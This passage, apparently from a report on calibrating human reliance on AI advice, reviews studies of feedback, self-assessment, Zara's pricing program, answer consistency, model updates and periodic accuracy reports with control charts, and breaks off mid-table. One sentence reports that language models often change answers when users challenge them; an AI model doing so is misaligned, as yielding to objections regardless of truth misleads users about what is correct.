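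People behaved very differently when the aid's answer came first. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. At every level of accuracy, students relied on the aid too much more often than too little, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13.

The order may matter because someone who sees the aid's answer first can save effort by accepting it, while someone who has already answered has to change her mind. The experiments also measured different things, decisions on individual slides in one design and a single choice about the whole series in the other. A participant could let the aid sway her about a faint shape and still want to be paid for her own judgement. A provider therefore can't infer from the 67% and 83% how many users would reject a good system in daily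 use, especially if its answer appears before they have formed their own.

### Feedback on the user's own answers

If users misjudge themselves, telling them how they are doing should help. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* with 80 students who acted as quality inspectors. Participants judged from the length of vertical bars whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with an aid that displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". Half of them had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse. After training, half of each group were still told after every decision whether they had been right.

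The researchers measured performance by d′, which shows how well someone can tell faulty products from intact ones, however ready they are to call a product faulty:

d′ = z(share of faulty products sorted out) − z(share of intact products sorted out)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is its inverse. Half of the products were faulty, so someone who makes both kinds of error equally often is right with probability Φ(d′/2). The last column of the table uses this formula.

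| | d′ | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Participants with the better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Participants with the better aid, feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Participants with the worse aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Participants with the worse aid, feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Without feedback, people with the better aid did not perform detectably better than people working alone. With feedback, they followed the aid more and did almost as well as the aid itself. People with the worse aid did worse than they would have done alone, and feedback didn't help them. On average, they followed the aid slightly more with feedback than without, and statistical tests showed no sign that feedback affected the use of the two aids differently.

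Wiczorek and Meyer argue that participants should have ignored the worse aid. That would have been safe, but the aid may still have been useful. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, a perfectly rational inspector with the same eyesight could have reached about 84% by letting the aid decide only the borderline products. Participants either couldn't tell which products were borderline or gave the aid too much weight.

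The experiment also casts doubt on the popular theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, a difference that was not significant, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. Their confidence when working alone did not predict how much they later used either aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect, but did not test, that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they take some advice even from a poor one and insist on contributing something themselves even when it is excellent. If so, a comparison of the two records would need to come with guidance on who should decide which cases.

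Each message in this experiment covered both records at once, so a participant who learned that "Pass" was wrong also knew whether the aid had been right. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, separated the two in a target-identification task in which the automation's reliability changed over time. Ten people received feedback on the automation's performance, and another ten received feedback on their own. Those who received feedback on the automation were better at noticing that its reliability had changed, especially when the change was large and lasted a long time. Neither trust ratings nor performance differed between the groups, though with groups this small, the study could have missed all but large differences. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how performance feedback affects users' trust and self-confidence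 when an automated system's reliability changes.

These results suggest that users need both records. From a record of her own accuracy, a user can learn how good an aid must be before she should follow it, but she needs the system's record to learn that the aid got worse last week.

### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people rely too little on AI because they overestimate their own performance. The 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, each with four options. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The table shows the results for the first set.

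| Participants' estimate of their own score | Final answers correct | Switch fraction | Accepted right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others, and the researchers conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. This is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way. A person counted as overestimating if her estimate was higher than her score, so anyone who scored badly was more likely to end up in this group. People could score badly by rejecting advice that is usually right, or through bad luck on six questions. The last column doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well, because overconfident people should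 be good at standing by their right answers and this group was the worst at it.

Between the two sets, some participants took a tutorial with four more questions, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The others answered the same questions without feedback. Among people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy fell significantly, from 73% to 55%, among the 37 who had underestimated themselves. The 50 who had overestimated themselves showed no significant change, going from 46% to 51%. He et al. suggest that the underestimators learned how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI.

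Chance could produce the same pattern, through regression to the mean. Suppose that every participant has a 60% chance of getting each question right and always guesses that she got four out of six. Those who get three or fewer right will count as overestimating themselves, and their average accuracy will be 42%. Those who get five or six right will count as underestimating themselves, with an average of 87%. On the next six questions, both groups will average 60%, with or without a tutorial.

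The participants' behaviour also gives little support to the idea that they began to feel superior. If they had, they should have switched to the AI's answers less often, but their switch fraction was 47% before the tutorial and 48% after it. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had taken the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set. They attribute this to opposite effects on people who had overestimated and underestimated themselves, but we would expect the same result if the tutorial had little effect on anyone. A provider therefore has no strong reason to withhold an accurate score from users who underrate themselves.

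### Price recommendations at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies how pricing managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, responded to a program that recommended prices for clearance sales. The managers used the program for years and their pay depended on the revenue they generated, whereas laboratory participants have little at stake and work with a system for an hour at most. The program forecast demand and suggested the prices that should bring in the most revenue each week. A 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

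In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed the program's recommended price in 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where a franchise ran them. When they disagreed, they usually set a lower price, often cutting a price the program had recommended leaving alone.

The managers seem to have been pursuing a different goal. Before the program existed, they watched figures on how quickly stock was selling and cut prices if some of it looked likely to remain at the end of the sale. Their screens still displayed those figures prominently. Each extra week a product would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by about one percentage point. A manager who wants to sell all her stock can reasonably think her prices are better than the program's, even if they bring in less money.

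Zara then changed the screen twice, hoping to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011, it added the manager's own result so far for each product group, calculated as revenue from the sale divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. In summer 2012, it added, beside that figure, the same manager's result for the same product group and week of the previous year.

Neither change showed how well the program's recommendations had done. The program recalculated its revenue forecast when a manager tried out a different price, but nobody had yet checked that forecast. When a manager overrode a recommended price, nobody could look up what it would have earned, because no customer had been offered that price.

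The first change had no detectable average effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. After the second, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers had trouble interpreting their revenue figure until they had something to compare it with. Participants in the loan and fake-review experiments may have had similar trouble with an accuracy figure shown on its own.

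The evidence for this effect is weaker than an experiment would provide. Zara made both changes for all managers at once, so the researchers used the own-store countries as a comparison group. But managers there also saw the new screens and had helped design them. The estimate is too low if the changes also led those managers to follow the program more, and too high if franchise managers were catching up for some other reason. The researchers call the results preliminary.

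They also report that the second change affected managers differently. The share of recommendations followed rose by 15 percentage points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell by 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Regression to the mean could account for at least part of this pattern as well, so the pattern doesn't establish that the comparison led managers who had relied on the program too much to rely on it less.

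Revenue also improved between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013. The pilot makes it plausible that following the program more often contributed to this, but the before-and-after figures can't establish it because collections, customers and economic conditions also differed. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average. The study supports giving people a meaningful benchmark for their own results, but it doesn't test the effect of showing them a system's record beside their own.

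### Making the comparison fair

A provider that shows both records has to score the system and the user on the same goal. If Zara had scored its managers on unsold stock and its program on revenue, both could have looked excellent.

The two records should also cover the same cases. Suppose a botanist correctly identifies 95% of common plants and 60% of rare ones, while a plant app correctly identifies 90% and 50%. She is more accurate than the app on both kinds. But if 80% of the app's requests are for common plants, its overall accuracy is 82%. If she records only the plants she chooses to study, and 80% of those are rare, hers is 67%. Seeing only these two overall figures would lead her to trust the app over her own judgment.

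Her record also has to consist only of answers she gave before seeing the app's. Otherwise it measures how well she does with the app's help. Answering first every time would tire her, so the app could ask her to do so on a random tenth of requests. This would also keep her record up to date if she came to rely on the app for everything else.

Only the questions on which the user and the system disagree show which is better, as in a comparison of two versions of a system. In the example from the start of this section, the aid is right 90% of the time and the user 80%. On 50 shared questions, they would disagree about 13 times, and the aid would be right in about 9 of those cases. If the two were equally good, the aid would still be right in at least 9 of 13 disagreements about 13% of the time. A provider should therefore wait for more cases or say that the result is uncertain.

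Who sees the comparison may also matter. A user who knows that her manager can see it might follow the system to protect herself, or override it to show that she is needed. The Zara study hints at the second reaction. When there were more prices to set, managers in own-store countries, who worked together at headquarters, overrode the program more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less. The researchers suggest that franchise managers found it easier to delegate because they had no colleagues nearby to compare themselves with. This explanation is a guess, since the two groups differed in other ways, but it is a reason to show the comparison only to the user unless there is a good case for sharing it.

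Even an accurate and private comparison can discourage people from overriding a system when they should. Participants in the speed-dating experiments tended to follow the model more after they saw on a screen that it had outscored them. If the user with 80% accuracy always followed the aid with 90% accuracy, she would score higher but get wrong the 8 questions that only she had answered correctly.

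"App 90%, you 80%" doesn't help her recognize those questions. A better message would be "You and the app disagreed on 26 plants. The app was right about 18 of them and you were right about 8, including 6 seedlings." She still learns that the app is usually right when they disagree, and the seedling count suggests where she should be slower to accept its answer. The message should also include the number of seedlings they disagreed on, because being right about 6 out of 8 is a good reason to trust her own eye on seedlings, while 6 out of 20 would be a reason not to.

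## Comparing an answer with earlier outputs

A user who can't check whether an answer is right can still compare it with the system's earlier outputs. For example, if a plant app identified a sapling as a field maple in May, the user can photograph it again in June and see whether the app gives the same name. The app could also show the user how its earlier advice turned out, or its maker could report how a new version compares with the old one. These comparisons need different records and support different conclusions.

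| Comparison | What the provider must store | What the user sees | What she may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, answered earlier and now | Both answers, the exact wording, the dates and the system's version | "May: field maple. Today: Norway maple." | Whether the answer is stable, which is limited evidence that it is right |
| Earlier advice on a similar matter, with its outcome | The advice, the circumstances, what the user did and what happened | "Last year's advice: plant out on 20 April. Result: frost killed four of six plants." | How one case went |
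| An old version of the system against a new one | Both versions' answers to the same scored cases | "Right on 85 of 100 plants, up from 80. Wrong on 10 that the old version got right." | Whether the system has improved on average, and where old habits may mislead her |

### How much agreement is worth

Getting the same answer twice is evidence that it is right only if the system could easily have given a different one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the system is right 80% of the time, and its errors on a second attempt are unrelated to those on the first. Both answers will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. They will therefore agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each will be right half the time.

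Real systems often make the same mistake twice. If a system with accuracy a simply repeats its first answer on a share r of all questions, and answers the rest afresh, the probability that an agreed answer is right is

[ra + (1 − r)a²] / [r + (1 − r)(a² + (1 − a)²)]

For an accuracy of 80%, this gives the following results.

| Share of questions on which the system repeats itself | Questions out of 100 with the same answer twice | Agreed answers that are right |
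|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 94% |
| 50% | 84 | 86% |
| 90% | 97 | 81% |
| 100% | 100 | 80% |

The system that most often gives the same answer twice is no more accurate than the others, and a match from it is the weakest evidence that the answer is right. A user can't tell from two matching answers how independent they were, but the provider can ask a set of scored questions twice and count how often the matching answers are right. It could then tell users, "When the app gives the same name twice, it is right 86% of the time."

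Agreement between two answers is stronger evidence that they are right when there are many possible answers. If the plant app had 20 wrong names to choose from, all equally likely, two independent answers that matched would be right 99.7% of the time. But wrong answers are seldom spread so evenly. An app that misnames a field maple will probably confuse it with the same similar-looking maple each time.

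When a system gives two different answers to the same question, the disagreement can help a user decide when to rely on her own judgment. Suppose a system answers 100 two-option questions twice and is right 80% of the time. If it always repeats its first answer on half of the questions and answers the other half independently each time, its two answers will agree on about 84. A user who is right 70% of the time will get about 83 right if she accepts the agreed answers and decides the other 16 herself, compared with 80 if she always accepts the system's first answer. The gain will be smaller if the questions on which the system contradicts itself are also hard for her.

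Software can make such comparisons before the user sees anything. *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement* (2024) describes a method that compares the content of several responses to the same request, and reports that it made generated biographies more factual. The user gets a better answer but isn't told that the responses differed.

### What people do with conflicting answers

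Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving an answer, participants read one, two or three passages from a language model and answered again. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The table combines the groups and shows how many people switched to the model's answer, or to the majority answer if the passages conflicted.

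| What the passages had in common | Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | Switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three gave the same answer | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflicting passages made people keep their own answer more often, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that people got better at telling when the majority was right.

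Lee and colleagues are more optimistic because they found, after adjusting for other differences between the groups, that people who read two conflicting passages did better on comprehension questions. They detected no benefit from three passages. The comprehension score also depended partly on whether the passages were correct, so it doesn't measure careful reading alone.

Participants may have reacted too strongly to disagreement among the answers. If three answers to a two-option question are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a two-to-one majority is also right 80% of the time. Yet people switched to the answer in a single passage in 14 of 15 cases, and to a two-to-one majority in only 38 of 54. Their reaction was partly reasonable, because nobody had told them how accurate the model was, and a contradiction is a good reason to lower one's estimate of its accuracy.

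Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied contradictions within a single response. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right on half of them. Participants agreed with the assistant's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. One self-contradictory response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

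People also accepted about 73% of the wrong answers that came with no explanation. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect and done little else. The researchers did not vary the contradictions deliberately, and only three of the twelve questions had them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Because no right answer came with a contradiction, the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject good advice.

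Both experiments showed people the conflicting statements at the same time, but someone who asks again after a month may have forgotten the first answer. The closest evidence on repeated questions is a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried the same questions again using follow-up prompts. Across 47 repeat attempts, people changed their final answer only three times, but their confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times. One reason they gave for feeling surer was seeing the same answer repeatedly, which is little reason for more confidence if ChatGPT was only repeating itself.

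Noticing that an answer has changed can also lead to useful checking. One participant saw that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

### When the later answer is better

The calculations above treat both answers as equally good, but the later one may use newer facts or correct an error. A museum that was open on Mondays in March may be closed on Mondays by October. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes replies to students in which ChatGPT acknowledged an error in a calculation and offered to redo it.

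It also quotes replies in which ChatGPT changed its answer to match a student's objection. Such a change is weak evidence that the student was right because, as Kim and colleagues note, language models often change their answers when users challenge them. A display of old and new answers should therefore show what happened in between, such as an update to the data, a different wording or an objection. The user should also ask again in a new conversation with memory switched off, because the assistant may otherwise draw on its first answer.

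Weather forecasters have long worried that changing a forecast will make the public trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington State on the coming Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. The storm was weaker than forecast, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration.

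Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether that worry is justified. In their first experiment, 363 students used forecasts from Monday and Tuesday to decide whether schools should close for snow on Wednesday. They then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

| | Average trust | Effect (Cohen's d) |
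|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts the same | 3.21 | |
| Forecast changed on Tuesday | 3.07 | 0.24 |
| Tuesday's forecast right | 3.35 | |
| Tuesday's forecast wrong | 2.93 | 0.79 |

An error lowered trust much more than a change did. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because wrong forecasts missed by 2 inches while changed forecasts moved by only 1.5 inches on average. The study also measured trust through ratings, which may not match what people do. Still, Burgeno and Joslyn's advice not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency seems sound, and it probably applies to an AI provider tempted to hide a changed answer.

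### Past advice and what came of it

An assistant that helps with gardening could remind users how its earlier advice turned out, as in the tomato example at the start of this section. No experiment appears to have tested whether such reminders affect how much users rely on the assistant. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave people feedback just after a decision, but a reminder comes much later, and someone has to choose which case to show.

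A provider that chooses which earlier outputs to show can make almost any system look good. If an assistant is right only half the time and has given advice on five similar matters, there is a 97% chance that at least one piece of advice turned out well, so the provider will nearly always have a success to show.

Users can also distort the record. If 16 of 20 pieces of advice worked, but a user reports all four failures and only four successes, the record will show a 50% success rate instead of 80%. To avoid choosing which earlier case to show by its outcome, the provider could always show the most recent similar case and add a count, such as "Frost killed plants in one of the six years you followed this advice."

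Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the advice. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to foresee than it was. If there was a 10% chance of frost after 20 April, planting on that date may have been sensible even though the plants died. The provider should store the estimated risk and the reasons when it gives the advice, because hindsight could also bias an explanation written afterwards. It should show this record before the outcome.

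The record needs enough context for the user to judge whether the cases are alike. An early frost in a past season is weak evidence about a gardener's tomatoes this year if she has since bought a greenhouse, or if she planted a week before the recommended date. But the more context the provider keeps, the more sensitive the record becomes. Many people would mind if a guest using a shared tablet saw a record of their debts or a medical symptom, though few would mind if it only covered their tomatoes. Users should be able to turn these reminders off and delete individual cases. The provider should then remove deleted cases from the count and state how many remain.

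Stored context can also change the new advice. An assistant with a record of last year's frost might suggest planting later this year. That may be an improvement, but the user then can't treat last year's result as a test of the new advice.

### An old version against a new one

An update can make a system more accurate and still cause trouble for people who knew the old version well. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that developers should consider whether an update fits users' earlier experience. Backward compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

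| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but compatibility is 87.5% (70/80). The two accuracy figures don't determine compatibility, which could be anything from 81% (65/80) to 100% with the same totals.

Whether the ten new errors matter depends on what the user has learned. Suppose a user knows exactly which 80 cases the old version gets right. She follows it on those and uses her own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, on the other 20, so she scores 94. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will score only 84, although the system has improved by five points. Once she has learned where the new version fails, she could score about 95. A user who always follows the system goes from 80 to 85. No real user knows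 a system this well, but the example shows why an update can harm the most careful users most.

Bansal and colleagues found in three high-stakes domains that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose a training objective that penalizes new errors more heavily. In a simple form, the developer minimizes

ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right

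where the loss measures how wrong the new version's answers are. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and a higher λ gives more protection to what users already rely on. Greater compatibility can come at the price of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting the update to each user to get a better balance between the two, which makes sense because an error on maples doesn't matter to someone who only photographs orchids.

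Compatibility is harder to measure for systems that don't always give the same answer. Zhang, Cai and Chen warn in *Beyond the Singular* that benchmark scores can be unreliable when they rest on one random output per question. The same problem affects comparisons between versions. The system described earlier, which is 80% accurate and repeats itself on half of all questions, would get only 72 of its 80 right answers right again on a second run. Its compatibility with itself would be 90%, so an update with 87.5% compatibility would be barely more disruptive than no update. A provider should therefore run each version several times and report the old version's compatibility with itself for comparison.

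A list of what has become worse is probably more useful to users than a compatibility score. The plant app could display the notice "The new version is right on 85 of 100 test plants, up from 80, but it gets 7 maples wrong that the old version got right." No experiment appears to have tested whether such a notice improves reliance.

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied a related change, an update that altered a model's explanations for its recommendations. In randomized experiments on two kinds of decision, the altered explanations did not affect how readily people adopted the recommendations. But they could change people's trust in the model and satisfaction with it, partly by changing how accurate people thought it was.

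### Showing that a system improves

*Algorithm Aversion and Demonstrating the Ability to Learn* (Berger et al., 2021) provides evidence that people respond to improvement. The study's 452 participants imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate for a bonus, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either "prediction software" or a human "industry expert". Some participants had also seen the adviser's estimates in the practice rounds, along with the true number of calls.

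One version of the adviser improved during practice, with its error falling from 12% to 4.5%. The other showed no trend. Its average error was lower (5.5%, against 6.3%), and the two versions had the same error in the eighth round. The table shows the average weight of advice in the ninth round, as a percentage.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
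| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Eight estimates with no improvement | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Eight improving estimates | 63.6% | 54.9% |

People gave much less weight to software after seeing it make errors without improving. They gave significantly more weight to software that improved, even though its overall record was worse. They still gave it less weight than they gave to software nobody had seen in action, so showing improvement seems only to have limited the damage from visible errors.

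Berger et al.'s hypotheses concerned how far people followed the advice, not whether they were right to do so. A rough calculation suggests that they responded in the right direction. In a pretest, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average. If a person's errors and the software's are unrelated and not biased in either direction, the best weight for the advice is

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (software's error)²]

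The best weight is 50% for software that is also off by 5.5%, and 60% for the improving software if its error stays at 4.5%. By this measure, participants gave the first kind of software too little weight and the improving kind about the right amount. The result needs some caution because the researchers excluded 184 of the 636 people who completed the study, some for failing an attention check and others for answering unusually fast or slowly.

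*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with 905 people. Participants preferred humans over AI less strongly when both had improved than when both had performed consistently well. This held for tattoo design as well as law, logistics and sales. These experiments don't show how improvement affects reliance, because preferring an adviser is different from following its advice.

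In Berger et al.'s experiment, participants had to notice the system's improvement themselves from eight separate results. The researchers recommend that companies point out improvement by showing how the system's performance compares with its previous advice and by issuing periodic reports, but they did not test either method.

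## Designing a periodic performance report

A periodic report lets a user regularly reconsider how much to rely on a system, and her conclusions depend on choices the provider makes before writing it. Suppose a small company uses an assistant to assign invoices to tax categories, and an accountant checks a random sample of 50 answers each month. The company's bookkeeper receives the report. For each new invoice, she can accept the assistant's category or work it out herself, which she does correctly 75% of the time.

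### From the period to the advice

The provider first has to choose a period long enough to collect a useful number of cases and short enough for the result to describe the system in use today. The provider should also wait to report until all the cases from that period have been checked. For example, if an accountant is checking the system's work on invoices and does the simple ones first, an early report will look too favourable.

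A report can cover a fixed window, such as one calendar month, or a rolling window, such as the latest six months. A rolling window contains more cases but responds slowly to change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and stays there, the first six-month figure after the fall will still be about 77%. A single bad month will also lower six reports in a row, and the figure will rise when that month drops out, even though the assistant hasn't improved. Showing both windows lets the bookkeeper see the latest result without relying on it alone.

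A periodic report should measure correctness, because the user has to decide whether to accept an answer. Summaries of usage, volume or satisfaction can look like performance reports, but they don't help with that decision. For example, SigNoz's *Bringing Observability to Claude Code* explains how engineering teams can monitor their use of Anthropic's coding assistant. High usage may mean that an assistant is useful, but it may also mean that people have to ask twice. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a correctness report on the same product. An outside group runs the assistant every day on a selection of programming tasks and looks for statistically significant declines. Some tasks in that benchmark are faulty, as described earlier, but the tracker can still detect a change because a faulty task that stays in the selection affects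 every day's score.

Last month's figure is a poor baseline for judging this month's result because it is just as uncertain. With 50 cases a month, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 16 points, compared with about 11 for the difference between one month and a well-measured baseline. Comparing only neighbouring months can also hide a slow decline. Some radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* suggested comparing an AI model's results with its initial performance, which avoids this problem.

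Even a good baseline can mislead if the mix of cases changes. Suppose an assistant is right on 89% of domestic invoices and 60% of foreign ones. If the share of foreign invoices rises from 30% to half, its overall accuracy falls from about 80% to about 74%, although its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. Users may not allow for a change in the mix. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to use an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five, but errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. A report should therefore mention a change in the mix, or recalculate the overall figure with the old mix.

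A breakdown by type of invoice shows such changes. However, each month's sample has only about 15 foreign invoices, so the provider should use the six-month window for the breakdown. The statement of uncertainty should include the number of cases and a range.

The report should also list changes to the system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier studies in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and in which just telling them about an update helped repair trust after a failure. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke University's health innovation institute lists the model's version, performance, uses and warnings on the "Model Facts" sheets it writes for clinicians. If an update falls within the six months, the provider should report the results before and after it separately, because the combined figure describes neither version.

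Finally, the report's advice should be based on the most reliable part of the record, and it is legitimate to recommend changing nothing.

### The same report at 80% and at 74%

Suppose the assistant gets 40 of the 50 checked answers right in July and 37 in August. Its baseline is 80%, measured on a large sample, and the mix of invoices has stayed the same.

| Part of the report | July | August |
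|---|---|---|
| Result | "The accountant confirmed 40 of 50 answers (80%)." | "The accountant confirmed 37 of 50 answers (74%)." |
| Uncertainty | "Accuracy was probably between 67% and 89%." | "Accuracy was probably between 60% and 84%." |
| Comparison | "This matches the baseline of 80%." | "This is below the baseline of 80%. With 50 answers, a result this low turns up by chance in about one month in five." |
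| Last six months | "240 of 300 correct (80%)." | "237 of 300 correct (79%)." |
| By type, last six months | "Domestic: 186 of 210 (89%). Foreign: 54 of 90 (60%)." | "Domestic: 186 of 210 (89%). Foreign: 51 of 90 (57%)." |
| System changes | "None." | "None." |
| What to do | "Accept domestic categories. Work out foreign ones yourself." | "We can't yet tell whether accuracy has changed. Keep accepting domestic categories and working out foreign ones yourself." |

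The headline "Accuracy down six points" would be true of the August sample, but the bookkeeper might think the assistant had become worse. "Accuracy steady" could also mislead, because the assistant could easily get 37 answers right even if its accuracy had really fallen to 70%.

The advice matters because the assistant's monthly figure of 74% is just below her own 75%, and if she looked only at that figure, she might stop using the assistant altogether. About 70 of every 100 invoices are domestic. She would get about 52 of those right by herself and about 62 if she accepted the assistant's answers.

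### Why frequent reports mislead

When a provider reports more often, each report covers fewer cases, and at least one report is more likely to show an apparent change that is due to chance. The table is calculated for an assistant whose accuracy stays at 80% all year and a provider that tests each report against the baseline at the 5% significance level. With monthly reports, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

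| Frequency | Checked answers per report | Margin of error | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | About 12 | ±23 points | 93% |
| Monthly | 50 | ±11 points | 46% |
| Quarterly | 150 | ±6 points | 19% |
| Yearly | 600 | ±3 points | 5% |

A bookkeeper who skips significance tests and reacts to every dip will also mistake chance variation for real decline. If she ignored the assistant after any month in which it scored below 75%, she would do so after about one month in five, even though its accuracy never changed. Developers who test coding assistants face the same problem. The operators of one daily tracker have acknowledged that 50 tasks a day give wide uncertainty intervals and that weekly totals are more sensitive to changes.

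### Control charts and running totals

Factories and hospitals have long used control charts, which plot results over time with limits around the normal range. A result outside the limits triggers an investigation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends these charts for medical AI. It distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change such as a new treatment guideline.

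A common choice is to set the limits three standard deviations from the expected value. For 50 answers at 80% accuracy, the expected number of right answers is 40 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8. The lower limit is then about 31.5, so the provider would investigate after a month with 31 or fewer right answers. August's 37 is well within the limits.

This rule treats each month separately, so it can overlook a long run of mediocre months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. After each checked answer, the provider updates a running total S:

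Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here w is the score for the latest answer. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the provider can add 3 points for a wrong answer and subtract 1 for a right one. These scores measure how strongly each result supports 70% over 80%. A wrong answer is 1.5 times as likely at 70% as at 80%, and a right one is 0.875 times as likely. The scores are roughly proportional to the logarithms of those ratios, which are about 0.41 and −0.13. At 80% accuracy, the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per answer and keeps returning to zero, while at 70% it tends to rise by 0.2 points per answer.

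Setting the alarm at 44 points causes false alarms about as rarely as the monthly limit does. The table gives the average time to an alarm with 50 checked answers a month, assuming a fall starts at the beginning of a month with the total at zero.

| Rule | Accuracy stays at 80% (false alarm) | Accuracy falls to 70% | Accuracy falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or fewer right in a month | 33 years | 7.1 months | 1.5 months |
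| Running total reaches 44 | 33 years | 3.7 months | 1.4 months |

The running total detects the smaller fall in about half the time and has little advantage for the larger one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* likewise describes CUSUM as well suited to small, gradual changes. August's 13 errors add 39 points, too few to trigger an alarm in any order if the total started the month at zero. If accuracy really had settled at 74%, the alarm would take nearly ten months on average to go off.

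The provider has to choose the threshold for the system it is monitoring. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) studied CUSUM charts designed for a set probability of false alarm in a given hospital. They found that the number of cases and the usual failure rate affect the results, so a fair evaluation has to account for both. The same would apply to customers with different numbers of checked answers.

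### How quickly people adapt

An alert is most useful if people are slow to notice a decline themselves. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and then learned whether it was advantageous. For half the participants, 80% of the AI's suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% were good in the last ten.

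*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed the results as a "stress test" of how people cope when AI becomes unreliable.

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Participants' final moves that were good |
|---|---|---|
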